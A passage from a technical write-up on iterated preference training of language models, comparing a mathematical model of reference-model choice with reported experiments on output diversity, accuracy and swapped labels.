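| Layers, learning only | 85; 35.2% | 85; 34.3% | 69; 37.5% | 33; 39.1% |
| Modules, learning and forgetting | 93; 27.3% | 100; 35.1% | 99; 6.7% | 63; 11.0% |
| Modules, learning only | 96; 31.4% | 95; 36.6% | 76; 34.3% | 7; 27.6% |

(The paper's own table of these results has the two scores the other way round. The labels here follow its text, which agrees with the second-round figures in its other tables.)

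The layer runs fit the theory well. The number of distinct lists fell from 82 to 5 in one run and from 85 to 33 in the other, while accuracy held up or rose. Diversity fell first, and no loss of quality had appeared by the fourth round. But Wang and colleagues do not report how well the model retained earlier passages after the third and fourth rounds, so a decline in retention could have gone unmeasured.

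The module runs fit less well. With the score that penalised forgetting, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 6.7% while 99 of the 100 lists were still different, so something other than concentration must have caused the drop. The researchers say that this score made both kinds of run collapse faster, but in the module runs the number of distinct lists fell much further with the learning-only score.

Wang and colleagues chose IPO partly because its target gap is finite, which they expected to preserve diversity. In their settings the target was 1, so a round of training aims to raise the odds of a better list over a worse one by a factor of at most about 2.7. When each round uses the newest model as its reference, these factors multiply, so four rounds allow a factor of about 55. After a single round, DPO left at least as many distinct lists as IPO (77 to 83, against 65 to 81 across different settings).

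The theory also concerns the variety of answers to a single prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues counted different lists across 100 passages. The fall in their count means that the model stopped adapting its choice to the passage, which may be because one list is good for nearly every passage. The model reached an accuracy of 36.5% when it was using only five lists, well above the 28.8% from always updating the last ten layers, so its choices were at least better than that simple rule.

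### Continuing, restarting and the reference model

Alpha sets only the reference model, against which each round measures change. At 1 the reference is the last checkpoint, and at 0 it is the initial model. The starting point of training has no effect in the mathematical model, because every round reaches the exact optimum of its loss. In practice training stops early, so the starting point matters a lot. If a developer continues from the newest model but measures change against the initial one, alpha is 0, yet the model will probably keep much of what it learned in earlier rounds.

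Restarting can also achieve more than the mathematical model predicts with alpha at 0. In the two-answer example, that setting leaves the model in the same place after the fifth round as after the first. But restarted models can improve if their data improves, as in iterative label refinement. The mathematical model doesn't capture this, because its list of answers and the judge's preferences never change. It also leaves out pairs labelled by their source, like those in the trait experiments.

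Another difference is that evidence never runs short in the mathematical model. Once the preferred answer in the example has reached 99.3%, only about 13 of every 1,000 on-policy pairs contain both answers, and the rest compare an answer with itself. Real training would therefore lose signal and slow down as the output narrows, which the calculation ignores.

Fu and Xue's experiment with blended references is the closest thing to a test of alpha on a real language model. If a model's unnormalized log-probabilities were linear in its parameters, averaging the newest and initial parameters would give exactly the reference in the update rule. Fu and Xue used learned blending weights and tried several rates of false labels. The figures are win rates against the supervised starting point after each of three rounds.

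| Labels swapped | Newest model as reference | Blended reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2%, 62.0%, 63.9% | 58.2%, 66.1%, 70.8% |
| 30% | 53.0%, 55.4%, 53.2% | 53.0%, 57.4%, 58.9% |
| 70% | 49.2%, 46.7%, 42.8% | 49.2%, 48.5%, 46.4% |

In the theory, swapping a share $p$ of the labels multiplies each round's push by $1-2p$, which is negative when $p$ is above one half. As the theory predicts, the model got steadily worse when 70% of the labels were swapped, and a reference that lagged behind slowed the decline.

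The other two rows do not match the theory. Swapping 30% of the labels makes the push weaker, but it still points the right way, so the theory does not explain the fall in the third round. With correct labels, a lagging reference should also slow improvement, yet the model improved faster with the blended reference. One possible explanation is that each real training run adds its own errors, and averaging several models cancels some of them. The calculation treats every round as exact, so it has no such errors to cancel.
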